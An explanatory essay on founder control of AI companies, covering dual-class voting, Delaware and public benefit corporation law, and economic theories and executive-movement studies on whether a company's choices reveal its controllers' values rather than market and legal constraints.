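# Founder control of AI companies, and whether a company's choices reveal its owners' values

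## What it means to control a company, and the two accounts of its behaviour

Founder control means that the people who started a company keep enough votes to choose its board of directors, even after outside investors own most of it. Many American technology companies work this way, including some that build advanced artificial intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls Meta with about 12% of its equity, according to the two law professors on the Council of Institutional Investors' podcast *Controllers Unbound with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel*. They count more than 900 US public companies with a controlling shareholder.

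When an AI company with a controlling owner publishes a model for anyone to download, delays a launch or turns away a military customer, the choice may reflect the owner's values, or anyone in the same position might have done much the same. The difference matters because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and their decisions about speed, testing and access affect many people who have no vote in them. If owners' values drive those decisions, an owner's death, a sale or a change of heart could alter how a company builds AI, so the public has reason to care who holds the shares. If competition and law drive them, replacing the owner would change little, and anyone who wants different conduct would do better to change the rules and incentives that all the companies face.

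### Owning, voting and managing

Delaware is the usual example of how a company makes decisions, because 68% of the companies in the S&P 500 index are incorporated there, according to *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026). Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors and otherwise vote on only a few large matters. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper on unequal voting rights, lists these as changes to the charter or bylaws, mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution. Shareholders have no right to direct daily operations, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. The board normally appoints the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The chief executive and other managers run the business.

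Shareholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But they normally need cause where directors serve staggered terms, and where one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. A board that dismisses a founder as chief executive may therefore lose its own seats soon afterwards if the founder has most of the votes.

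A sole trader owns and runs the business and makes all its decisions, but in a company different people can own, vote and manage. An economic stake is the share of a company's profits and value that a person owns. Voting control means holding enough votes to determine the outcome of shareholder decisions, most importantly who sits on the board. A controller is the person or group with voting control, whether or not they also manage the company.

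### How 15% of a company can outvote the other 85%

A common way to separate voting power from financial ownership is to issue dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes with different numbers of votes per share. Founders usually hold the class with more votes. According to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one, and Elon Musk was to own most of the Class B shares after the company's stock market listing.

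Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 15 that carry ten votes each, and outside investors own 85 that carry one vote each. The founder has 15% of the company's value but casts 150 of the 235 votes, or 63.8%.

A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares, each carrying *k* votes while every other share carries one, casts *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. That is a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). At ten votes to one, a founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) note in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that Lyft and Pinterest listed with a ratio of twenty to one. At that ratio, the threshold is below 5%.

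The threshold also determines how many shares a founder can sell without losing the majority. High-vote shares often become ordinary ones when their holder sells them. In that case, a founder who sells five of the 15 has 100 votes against 90 and keeps the majority, but selling a sixth leaves 90 against 91. Issuing new shares to raise money reduces the founder's control more slowly. If the founder keeps all 15 shares, the company can issue 64 new one-vote shares to investors and the founder still has a majority. A 65th would tie the vote at 150 each.

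Non-voting shares remove that limit, since a company can issue them, or a founder can sell them, without changing who holds the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Snap's two founders, who each owned about 18% of the company when it listed in 2017, could sell down to 1.4% each and still control it together. More than 80% of the 122 controlled dual-class companies they studied had rules that would let the controller keep a majority of the votes with less than 10% of the equity.

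### Other routes to control

Some companies' charters give particular shareholders extra voting power. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company however few shares it owns, and by early 2015 it owned 1.78%. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the board with less than 11% of the equity. At Bumble, the dating-app company, a share carries ten votes if it belongs to one of a named group of early holders, and one vote otherwise.

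Private contracts can also affect who controls a company. Shareholders may agree to vote together, a company may promise an early investor the right to nominate directors, and employees may sign over the votes on their shares to insiders. A golden share is a single share with special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions. Delaware also allows a company's charter to give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and to give those directors more votes than the others. A trust or a charitable foundation can therefore hold a class of shares with little or no claim on profits and still appoint most of the board.

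Control does not always require a majority of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel estimate in the podcast that about 30% is enough when the other shares are scattered among thousands of holders, many of whom never vote. Delaware courts used to judge such cases on their facts, and they found that Musk controlled Tesla, for some purposes, with 21.9% of the votes, according to *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025). Under a 2025 statute known as SB 21, a person who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board counts as a controlling stockholder only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial authority. This threshold determines which deals a court will examine closely, but it does not reduce the boardroom influence of a founder with 25% of the votes.

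### Lighter rules for controlled companies, and wider purposes for some

American stock exchanges relax their rules for a "controlled company", one in which a single person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. Shares under a voting agreement can count towards that majority, according to Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018). Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on executive pay and board nominations. It chooses whether to claim the status and must disclose the exemptions it uses.

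Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek long-term value for stockholders, and may weigh the interests of staff, customers or the public only as a means to that end, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, have chosen instead to be public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

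Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. An informed and disinterested decision meets a director's duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private public benefit corporation raised capital it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their ownership from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Current and former stockholders sued and lost. The court held that directors of such a company must balance all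 three interests when selling control, and cannot simply seek the best price. The public benefit form therefore gives directors more discretion but requires very little of them. It gives a controller with a cause much the same legal protection as a board that puts revenue first.

### The two accounts

The owner-values account holds that a company's main choices follow from its controllers' values. The first argument for it is that controllers have job security. In a company without a controller, a chief executive who spends shareholders' money on a private cause risks a takeover or dismissal. A controller faces neither threat, and Lipton (2019), in *After Corwin*, calls this immunity to ordinary market discipline the most salient fact about controlling shareholders. A controller with a small economic stake also has less financial reason for restraint, because other people bear most of the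 cost, so the founder in the example above loses only 15 cents of every dollar the company gives up. Courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, a policy that the state of Delaware advertises in *The Delaware Way*, and whether to release a model openly is the sort of business decision that judges leave alone.

The legal limits have also loosened. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Controllers Unbound* that after SB 21, a controller whose interests conflict with those of other shareholders will usually need approval from only two formally independent directors, and can replace them if they refuse. They worry mostly that controllers will enrich themselves, but a controller could also use the power to replace uncooperative directors to advance a cause. Some of a leader's power does not come from votes. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that star chief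 executives have significant power over boards because directors and investors think them uniquely valuable.

On the constraint account, markets, boards, investors, staff and law largely determine a company's choices, whoever controls it. Shareholder votes decide who runs the company, but people who own no shares can still limit what that person does. Customers can leave, researchers can join a rival, and governments can ban a product. A company that gives up profit for its controller's ideals has less to spend on chips and salaries than its competitors, and in time it may have to drop the ideals or fall behind. Investors also decide which founders to back, so the current controllers may be the ones whose convictions happened to suit the market.

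The need for capital is probably the constraint account's strongest argument. In the Delaware case, a company that needed money agreed to terms that would give its lenders most of its stock. Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude, however, that the prospect of more expensive capital would not restrain controllers of public companies enough. That seems fair for a company that funds itself from profits, but less certain for one that has to raise large sums repeatedly to train its next model.

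Neither account needs to be true of every decision. Both are claims about how much discretion a leader has, meaning the range of choices a leader can make without losing the job or causing the company to fail. Their predictions differ most clearly when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | If controllers' values decide | If constraints decide |
|---|---|---|
| A new controller takes over and the market stays the same | The company's main policies move towards the newcomer's values | Little changes beyond style and personnel |
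| The market changes and the controller stays | Core policies hold, even when they cost money | Policies follow the market, whatever the controller has said before |
| Companies with different controllers face the same demand | They respond differently, in line with their controllers' values | They respond alike |

Real events are rarely this clear. Controllers often leave because the business is in trouble, and a new policy may then result more from the trouble than from the new controller. When a founder picks a like-minded successor, policy may stay the same even if it depends entirely on the controller's values. And a controller who wants above all to win will follow every change in the market out of conviction, which to outsiders looks the same as being forced to by the market.

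### Values, beliefs and financial interest

Suppose a controller clearly shaped a decision, say by holding back a powerful model for six months. She may have done it because she cares about the people the model could harm, whatever the delay costs. That is a value, something she wants for its own sake, apart from profit. She may instead have thought the delay was good business, based on a belief about what will be profitable or dangerous, such as that an accident would ruin the company. Or she may have acted out of financial interest, because she owns part of another company that gains from the delay.

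The best-known theory of why founders want control is largely about beliefs. Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that entrepreneurs hold on to control so that they can pursue a strategy they sincerely think will beat the market, even if investors come to doubt it. If the strategy works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings. Goshen and Hamdani distinguish this shared gain from the pride, fame or political power that only the entrepreneur enjoys.

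Their example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company. They wanted cars to sell at once, he wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the company down. Investors also controlled his second company, and when he resisted again they replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and built it his way. The story is good evidence that control affects what a company does. It is much weaker evidence about values because, as the story is told, Ford was backing a hunch about how to make money. Such a finding would count against the constraint account but give little support to the owner-values account.

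Mixed motives make it harder to infer a founder's values from a company's choices. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes the danger of a founder who pursues a costly, fanciful vision that strengthens his personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. Such a founder may well believe that the vision will be profitable. Inferring his values therefore depends largely on finding choices that gave up profit the company could have had, and on knowing what he expected when he made them. A founder who knowingly gives up profit, with nothing to gain elsewhere, reveals a value. The company's financial results would look the same if he had instead misjudged the market, which would reveal a mistaken belief.

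## When an owner's values can shape a company, in theory

An owner who gives up profit for a cause earns less than one who does not, and economists have long disagreed about how much that matters. Some argue that competition gradually replaces such owners or pushes them to behave like other owners. Others point to businesses where competition is weak, or where influence over the company is part of what the owner pays for. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and AI companies meet some of those conditions much better than others.

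### Selection by profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared the economy to natural selection. Companies that make profits survive and companies that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict where the traffic would soon be without knowing the travellers' reasons. If the petrol moved to a different road, the traffic would move too, even if no traveller changed course.

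An industry can therefore change its behaviour even if no owner changes their mind. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. The companies that already used less labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average surviving company will use less labour than before. If that is right, interviews with founders are a poor guide to why an industry behaves as it does.

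Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used a similar argument to defend the assumption that businesses maximise their returns. He argued that businesses that fell far short of this would not last long, so the assumption could be useful even if no businessman consciously tried to maximise returns. He thought that asking businessmen to explain their decisions was about as informative as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives.

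Alchian's version leaves owners more room to act on their values. He required only that a company make some profit and do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A company that could earn $10 billion and needs $1 billion to stay in business can spend the difference on its owner's convictions. Competition prevents this only if rivals that spend less on convictions can use the money they save to take the company's customers, staff or supplies.

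Luck also protects owners from selection. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted for decades may likewise have been lucky, and an owner can act on an expensive conviction for years because the company does well at something else. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how profitable behaviour persists and spreads. If a company succeeds without knowing why, its rivals cannot learn from it.

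### The price of a prejudice

Gary Becker's work on discrimination shows how to put a price on an owner's values. His encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, which restates the model from his 1957 book, treats prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. Suppose two groups of workers are equally productive, but one earns $20 an hour and the other $17 because many employers avoid the second group. An employer who hires only from the first group pays $3 an hour more than she has to, so her prejudice must be worth at least $3 an hour to her. If the gap widened to $5 and she began to hire from both groups, an observer could infer that her prejudice was worth between $3 and $5 an hour to her.

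An employer without the prejudice can hire the cheaper workers and make more money. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that if enough such employers enter the market, their demand for those workers can close the wage gap. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) summarises Becker as predicting that competition between companies would drive discrimination out of the market in the long run.

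In the encyclopedia entry, Becker was more cautious. He noted that discrimination persisted in competitive economies and at times flourished there. How much discrimination workers face depends on how prejudice varies between employers, as well as on its average level. If the minority is small, a few unprejudiced employers can hire all of its members at full pay, however prejudiced the other employers are. The others can then carry on as before at no cost. Something similar could happen when one AI company turns away a type of customer that its rivals will serve. The refusal may last for years because it costs the company little, but those customers still get the product from a rival.

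Competition also doesn't remove a taste that customers share. An unprejudiced shopkeeper whose customers are prejudiced may lose money by hiring fairly. Similarly, a cautious AI company can prosper if its customers will pay for caution, but an owner who cared nothing for safety would then run it in much the same way. Becker added that when law or union rules keep a minority's wages from falling, discriminating costs employers nothing, so they do more of it. Owners are freest to follow their values when doing so costs them little, but their conduct then shows the least about how strong those values are.

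### Pressure to conform

Companies may come to resemble each other even where competition does not force them to. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field were now becoming alike because of pressure from the state and the professions more than from the marketplace. They described three kinds of pressure: coercive pressure from politics and the need to look legitimate, mimetic pressure from copying others under uncertainty, and normative pressure from the shared standards of a profession. They did not claim that this similarity makes organisations more efficient.

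Alchian had also expected that when nobody knows which policy will be profitable, companies will copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common. He added that managers who follow custom avoid making decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong.

These arguments support the constraint account without relying on profit. They also make similarity between companies harder to interpret. If five AI companies publish similar safety policies, the market may have rewarded those policies, regulators may have asked for them, the same few specialists may have carried their ideas between companies, or the owners may simply agree. Conformity should be strongest where companies face the same authorities, hire from the same profession and are unsure what works. It should be weaker in a company whose founder needs nobody's approval, although even that founder has to hire from the profession.

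### Owners who want influence as well as income

Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, began by arguing that an owner with expensive tastes usually does best to run the company for maximum profit and spend the money privately. This seems to support the constraint account. They argued that indulging a taste through the company makes sense only when the company offers something the owner cannot buy as well elsewhere, such as winning baseball's World Series or influencing public opinion. They called the scope for such rewards a company's "amenity potential", and expected owners to keep especially tight control of sports clubs and media companies.

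Demsetz and Lehn tested the idea on 511 large US companies. After allowing for size, regulation and risk, they found that the five largest shareholders held about 13 percentage points more of the shares at media companies than at others. Families and individuals accounted for almost all of that difference. Institutional investors, which have less reason to care what a newspaper prints, did not hold significantly more of media companies than of others. Demsetz and Lehn also found about two major owners per club at 121 professional sports clubs, compared with 0.43 per company in the main sample. The clubs were smaller, which explains part of the gap.

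These figures show who held the shares, but give only indirect evidence of what the holders did with them. Demsetz and Lehn considered this explanation more speculative than their others, and media companies made up only about 3% of the sample. A footnote in their paper gives more direct evidence of owners' conduct, from three companies whose share prices rose soon after their dominant owners died. Gulf and Western's shares rose 42%, Disney's 25% and Chock Full O'Nuts's 22%. Financiers had blamed Disney's earlier low share price on Walt Disney's policy of keeping many of his films off television. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, and Walt Disney may have kept his films back because he thought they would be worth more later, in which case the policy reflected a belief about profit.

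The same ambiguity appears in their account of Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. In 1984 it tried to issue shares with ten votes each, to protect the control of the Bancroft family, which owned 56% of the company. The chairman said the purpose was to preserve a "quasi public trust philosophy". He also said the family's protection of the newspaper's independence had been crucial to its financial success. If he was right about that, an owner interested only in money might have protected that independence too.

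AI companies plausibly offer their owners a lot of this kind of reward. A person who wants to influence how a powerful technology develops, or the answers millions of people get from its products, cannot easily do so by giving money away. That gives founders a reason to want control, although a founder who expects to make a fortune also has a reason to want it.

### How leaders see the world, and how much they can do about it

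Management researchers Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued in *Upper Echelons* (1984) that an organisation partly reflects its senior managers. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so their experience and values affect which facts they notice, how they interpret them and which option they prefer. Since researchers can rarely measure values directly, Hambrick and Mason proposed using observable traits such as age, education, career background and wealth to predict strategy.

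That makes the theory testable, but it doesn't separate values from beliefs. A former engineer may invest heavily in research because she loves it, or because her training convinced her that it is profitable. A correlation between leaders' backgrounds and their companies' spending would support the idea that leaders matter, but it wouldn't show whether their values or their beliefs were responsible.

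Three years later, Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to explain why leaders seem to matter a great deal in some companies and hardly at all in others. They argued in *Managerial Discretion* (1987) that leaders have different amounts of freedom to act. A chief executive has more discretion in a growing industry with varied products, and when the results of actions are uncertain. Regulation, powerful outside parties and heavy fixed investment reduce it, as do company characteristics such as size, age and a board with its own ideas. Leaders also differ in how many options they can think of and how skilfully they win people over, so two chief executives with the same formal powers may have different amounts of discretion. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of a company's conduct depends on the individual executive, using statistical studies of executives who move between companies.

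### A founder who weighs harm against profit

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, modelled a founder who cares about money and also about the harm her company causes. She can run it cleanly, or run it in a way that earns more but damages other people. She puts a weight on that damage, from zero if she ignores it to one if she counts it in full. She chooses the clean option when

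weight × damage > profit given up.

In their example, the dirty option earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage, while the clean option earns $100 and causes none. The clean option earns the owner $50 less, so she chooses it only if the weight she gives the damage is above 50/60, or five sixths. If the pollution did $200 of damage, a weight just above one quarter would be enough.

Like Demsetz and Lehn, Hart and Zingales asked whether the owner could get what she wants more easily outside the company. A company that wants to give to charity may as well pay the money to its shareholders and let them choose their own charities. Their argument for acting through the company applies to harm that nobody can cheaply undo afterwards. Their example was Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by spending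 the profits on gun control. An AI company that lets anyone download a model is in a similar position, because its owner cannot later pay to have every copy deleted.

Hart and Zingales expected public companies to lose such scruples over time, a tendency they called "amoral drift". Suppose investors value a clean company at $100. A buyer who cares only about money can offer $120, take over, make it dirty and earn $150. Each small shareholder knows that selling their own shares will not decide the outcome, so even those who would have voted against the change accept the offer. Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company for $150 and turn it into a clean one worth $100. Hart and Zingales acknowledged that American takeover law and companies' own defences have made such bids much harder.

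A founder who wants to prevent the drift can keep high-vote shares, appoint a board of like-minded people or give a large block of shares to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did. A founder can also write a mission into the company's charter, though Hart and Zingales doubted that courts would enforce one. The weak duties of directors at public benefit corporations suggest they were right.

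More surprisingly, their analysis shows that tougher competition can reduce the cost of acting on principle, even as it puts the principled company out of business. Suppose a company can make ten units, at a cost of $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. When the price is $10, the dirty method earns $40 and the clean one $20, so choosing the clean method costs the company $20 in profit. When competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, and a company that refuses to use the dirty method does better to close. The dirty method would have earned only $10, so refusing to use it now costs $10, half as much as before.

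Hart and Zingales gave reasons to be cautious about this result. Managers and workers may want the company to survive no matter what, and shareholders may care less about ethics as they become poorer. Rivals' behavior also matters. If a company with one competitor chooses the clean method and has higher costs, the competitor may take the whole market and do more damage than the two would have done together. A founder who cares about the total harm may then decide to compete after all. In AI, someone who fears a dangerous technology could stay out of the race or try to build it before a less careful company does. The same value can therefore lead to opposite actions, depending on what its holder believes about rivals.

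### When the money comes before the profit

Alchian's test was realised profit. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips before it has earned any profit would fail that test, but it can survive as long as investors expect profits later. Those investors have little evidence to go on, so a founder can raise money for a policy she favours on principle if she can also present it as a good strategy, which she may well believe it is.

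Dependence on investors can also bring discipline sooner, because a company could lose its next funding round after one badly timed delay. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes shareholders who press companies to take environmental and social action that may reduce market value. Whether a founder's values survive this dependence therefore depends largely on whether the investors are willing to fund them or insist on their own.

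Demsetz and Lehn found that the more capital a business needs, the harder it is for a few people to own most of it, because they would have to risk so much of their wealth on one company. They also found that close control is worth more in an unpredictable business, where outsiders struggle to tell bad management from bad luck. When a company faces both pressures, high-vote shares can help its founder keep control with a smaller stake, but investors can still use its need for money to bargain for board seats or vetoes.

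The theories of conformity and discretion also lead to mixed predictions about AI developers. These companies rely on similar suppliers and a small pool of researchers, which should make them more alike. Their need for heavy investment also reduces their leaders' discretion. But leaders have more freedom in a fast-growing field where nobody knows which strategy will succeed, as is the case in AI.

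Dependence on a few funders probably constrains these companies more than price competition does. If so, controllers would likely have the most freedom just after raising money, or once product revenue can pay for the next model. They would likely have the least when cash is running low, even if their share of the votes has not changed.

### Three companies that delay for different reasons

A simple model combines these arguments. A controller chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

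π(*a*) + *w* × *v*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the profit she expects from the action, *v*(*a*) is how well it serves her personal values, and *w* is the weight she gives those values against money. She can choose only among actions that the law and other people with a veto permit, and that keep the company alive. The constraint account amounts to saying that the list of possible actions is usually short, or that the profits at stake are too large for values to matter. The owner-values account requires a longer list and a controller who gives real weight to something besides profit.

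Suppose that three companies have each finished a product. Releasing it now earns 10 and delaying it earns 7.

Controller A sees no danger in release, but she values delay for its own sake as much as 4 of profit. Delay is therefore worth 7 + 4 = 11 to her and release is worth 10, so she delays.

Controller B cares only about money. He thinks release has a 20% chance of going wrong and losing 20. He expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from release, so he also delays.

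Company C's controller would like to release, but a regulator has forbidden it. The company delays.

An outsider sees three identical decisions. A's reflects a value, B's a belief and C's a constraint. The differences appear only when circumstances change.

| What changes | Controller A | Controller B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Delays (11 against 10) | Delays (7 against 4) | Delays |
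| Delay earns only 5 | Releases (10 against 9) | Delays (5 against 4) | Delays |
| B's feared chance of a loss falls to 5% | Delays (11 against 10) | Releases (8.5 against 7) | Delays |
| The regulator lifts the ban | Delays (11 against 10) | Delays (7 against 4) | Releases (10 against 7) |

A higher cost of delay changes A's decision, better news about the danger changes B's, and permission changes C's. A's value is sincere, but she gives way when delay becomes expensive because people will give up only so much for most of their values. She was willing to give up 3 but not 5, so the value she puts on delay lies somewhere between, as with Becker's employer.

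The size of the change also matters. If delay earned only 3, B would release too, and the test would no longer distinguish him from A. If delay earned 6.5, neither would change his decision.

A company's need to survive can completely hide one of its owner's values. Suppose A's company must earn at least 8 to repay a loan. Delay would earn only 7 and the company would fail, so she releases, although she cares about delay as much as before. Her decision would show only that her values did not outweigh the company's survival.

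Many real controllers will have mixed motives. Suppose a controller, D, values delay at 2 and sees a 5% chance of the loss of 20. She expects 8.5 from release, while delay is worth 7 + 2 = 9 to her, so she delays. If she placed no value on delay itself, she would compare 8.5 with 7 and release. If she didn't fear the loss, she would compare 10 with 9 and also release. The delay needed both motives, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it.

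A controller's economic stake also affects what a costly choice reveals. A founder with 15% of the shares bears only 0.45 of the delay's cost of 3, so she could order it with much less conviction than a sole owner would need. To judge how strongly a founder holds a value, one should therefore look at what the choice cost her personally.

### What choices can reveal

The reasoning behind these comparisons comes from the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. He wanted to work out what consumers prefer from what they buy rather than what they say. His method assumes that people choose consistently. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the second basket on a day when she could still afford the first. An economist who observes her choices at many different prices can gradually work out her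 preferences.

A single purchase reveals much less about a shopper. It shows that she preferred that basket to the others she could afford, but not what she liked about it or how much more she would have paid. The same is true of a company that delays a product once. Shop prices are also public, whereas outsiders usually have to guess which options a company's controller had, what each would have earned and what the controller expected to happen. Those expectations matter because two controllers with the same values can make different choices if they disagree about the facts.

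Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) raised the deeper problem that people do not always choose what they prefer. His example was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess. Two selfish prisoners might stay silent because they follow a shared code. Someone who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that each cared about the other.

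AI companies could be in a similar position if they all agreed to test their models for longer before release. A controller might keep to the agreement while privately wishing to launch first, and so look more concerned about safety than she was. Her values would become clearer if a rival broke the agreement. She would probably soon break it too if she had kept to it only because the others did, but if she valued the testing itself, she would continue at least until the cost became too high.

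## Studies of executives who move, die or fall ill

Outsiders rarely see one leader face the same decision under different conditions, but they can compare a company's choices before and after its leader changes. If policy depends on the person in charge, it should change when that person leaves, and their next company should adopt some of it. Economists have looked for both patterns in the accounts of thousands of companies. They have also studied companies whose chief executive was in hospital, and so temporarily absent but not replaced.

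### Following managers from job to job

A company may pay low dividends because its chief executive dislikes paying them, or because it has always needed the cash. If she spends her whole career there, researchers cannot tell which. But suppose Company A usually pays out 20% of its earnings and Company B 10%. Under a new chief executive, A pays 30%. She then moves to B, which starts to pay 20%. Both companies paid ten percentage points more than usual while she was there, which suggests that she caused the increase.

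In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) applied this reasoning to large US companies between 1969 and 1999. They used lists of chief executives at the 800 largest companies and, from 1992, of the five best-paid executives at 1,500 listed companies. They kept the executives who had spent at least three years at each of two companies, which left just over 500 people at about 600 companies. Of these people, 117 moved from one chief executive job to another, and 63% of those moves were to a different industry.

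For each policy, they estimated an equation of this form:

policy = company effect + year effect + current finances + manager effects + remainder.

The company effect is whatever stays the same about a company over the years, and a manager effect is whatever stays the same about a person in both jobs. Economists call both fixed effects. Bertrand and Schoar first measured how much of the variation in each policy the other factors explained without the managers, then added the managers and measured the increase. Their measure, adjusted R-squared, includes a deduction for every extra factor, because even a useless factor will explain a little by chance.

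The increase averaged more than four percentage points across the policies they studied.

| Policy | Explained by company, year and finances | After adding chief executives | After adding other top managers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |

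The differences between individual managers were large. The average company in the sample made about 0.8 acquisitions a year. In a ranking of managers by their effect on that number, a manager a quarter of the way up lowered it by about 0.5, and one three quarters of the way up raised it by about 0.4.

In the table, chief executives account for most of the increase for dividends, but only one of the five points for research and three of the eleven for acquisitions. Division heads and chief operating officers mattered a good deal for acquisitions. An AI company's research choices may similarly depend as much on its chief scientist as on its founder.

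Bertrand and Schoar also tested more directly whether managers' habits carried over. They measured how far each manager's first company had departed from its expected policy, and used that to predict the departure at the second. If the first company spent one unit more than expected on research, the second typically spent 0.65 units more than expected. The figure was 0.80 for dividends and 0.49 for acquisitions. For capital investment it was only 0.05, even though adding managers had explained more than half of the remaining variation in investment. So managers can appear to explain much of the variation in a policy even when they carry almost none of it to their next company.

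### Did the board want the policy already?

Nobody assigns executives to companies at random, so Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect. They offered two interpretations of their results. Managers may impose their own style on a company, especially where oversight is weak. Or a board may first decide what it wants, such as rapid growth through acquisitions, and then hire someone with a record of buying companies. In either case, acquisitions would rise after the new chief executive arrived. Under the second interpretation, the manager carries out a change that the board chose, possibly in response to the market.

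They had some evidence against the second reading. They pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years before the real date, and found almost no trace of the manager's style in those years. For research spending, the figure fell from 0.65 to 0.09. The companies had therefore not begun to change course before the manager came. Bertrand and Schoar also found no reliable tendency for particular styles to cluster in particular industries, as one might expect if boards were matching people to circumstances. But they conceded that a board might choose a new policy and wait for the new manager before starting it, and the timing test cannot detect that.

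A cleaner test needs departures that the board did not plan. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) compared exogenous departures, which happen for reasons unrelated to the company's business, with all others. An earlier version covered 8,615 US companies from 1990 to 2007, according to the researchers' own summary, which Small (2011) posted in *Managers Who Lack Style*. They counted deaths and health problems as exogenous and, in parts of the analysis, ordinary retirements too.

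Fee and colleagues tested whether policy became more variable after a leader died. If each leader has a personal style that the board cannot fully foresee, a change of leader should move policy by an unusual amount in one direction or the other. The average change in borrowing would not show this, because some successors would borrow more than their predecessors and others less, and the changes would cancel out.

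Company policy did not change abnormally after exogenous departures. The earlier version of the paper reported no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability. After other departures, such as dismissals, policy changed by abnormally large amounts. One would expect this pattern if boards replace leaders when they want a new policy. It supports the constraint account, at least for hired executives and these financial policies.

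The new policy may still have depended on who carried it out. Fee and colleagues found that the changes after planned departures were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. If any competent manager could have carried out the policy, the number of candidates should not matter much. They concluded that leaders' styles probably do affect policy, but in ways that boards anticipate when they hire. A board that loses a leader it was happy with can look for a similar one, and policy will then hold steady even if it depends heavily on who is in charge.

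Deaths are also rare, and they happen disproportionately to older leaders at older companies. A study that finds no abnormal changes after these deaths is therefore weaker evidence about a young company whose founder is still deciding what it should do.

### Finding a style where there is none

Fee and colleagues also reported that managers did not carry their styles from one employer to another, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar. The disagreement is partly statistical. Bertrand and Schoar relied on a standard F-test, which measures how likely manager effects as large as those observed would be if every manager's true effect were zero. Fee and colleagues argued that this test is inappropriate for identifying style.

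Slow changes in company policy can be mistaken for a manager's influence. Suppose a company's debt drifts up from 20% of its capital to 40% over twenty years, for reasons that no manager controls. Debt will be well above the company's average in each of the last five years. Because high debt in one year largely explains high debt in the next, those five years provide little more evidence than one. A test that treats them as independent will wrongly attribute the high debt to the preferences of whoever was in charge. Across hundreds of managers and companies with drifting policies, such a test can show strong manager effects where none exist.

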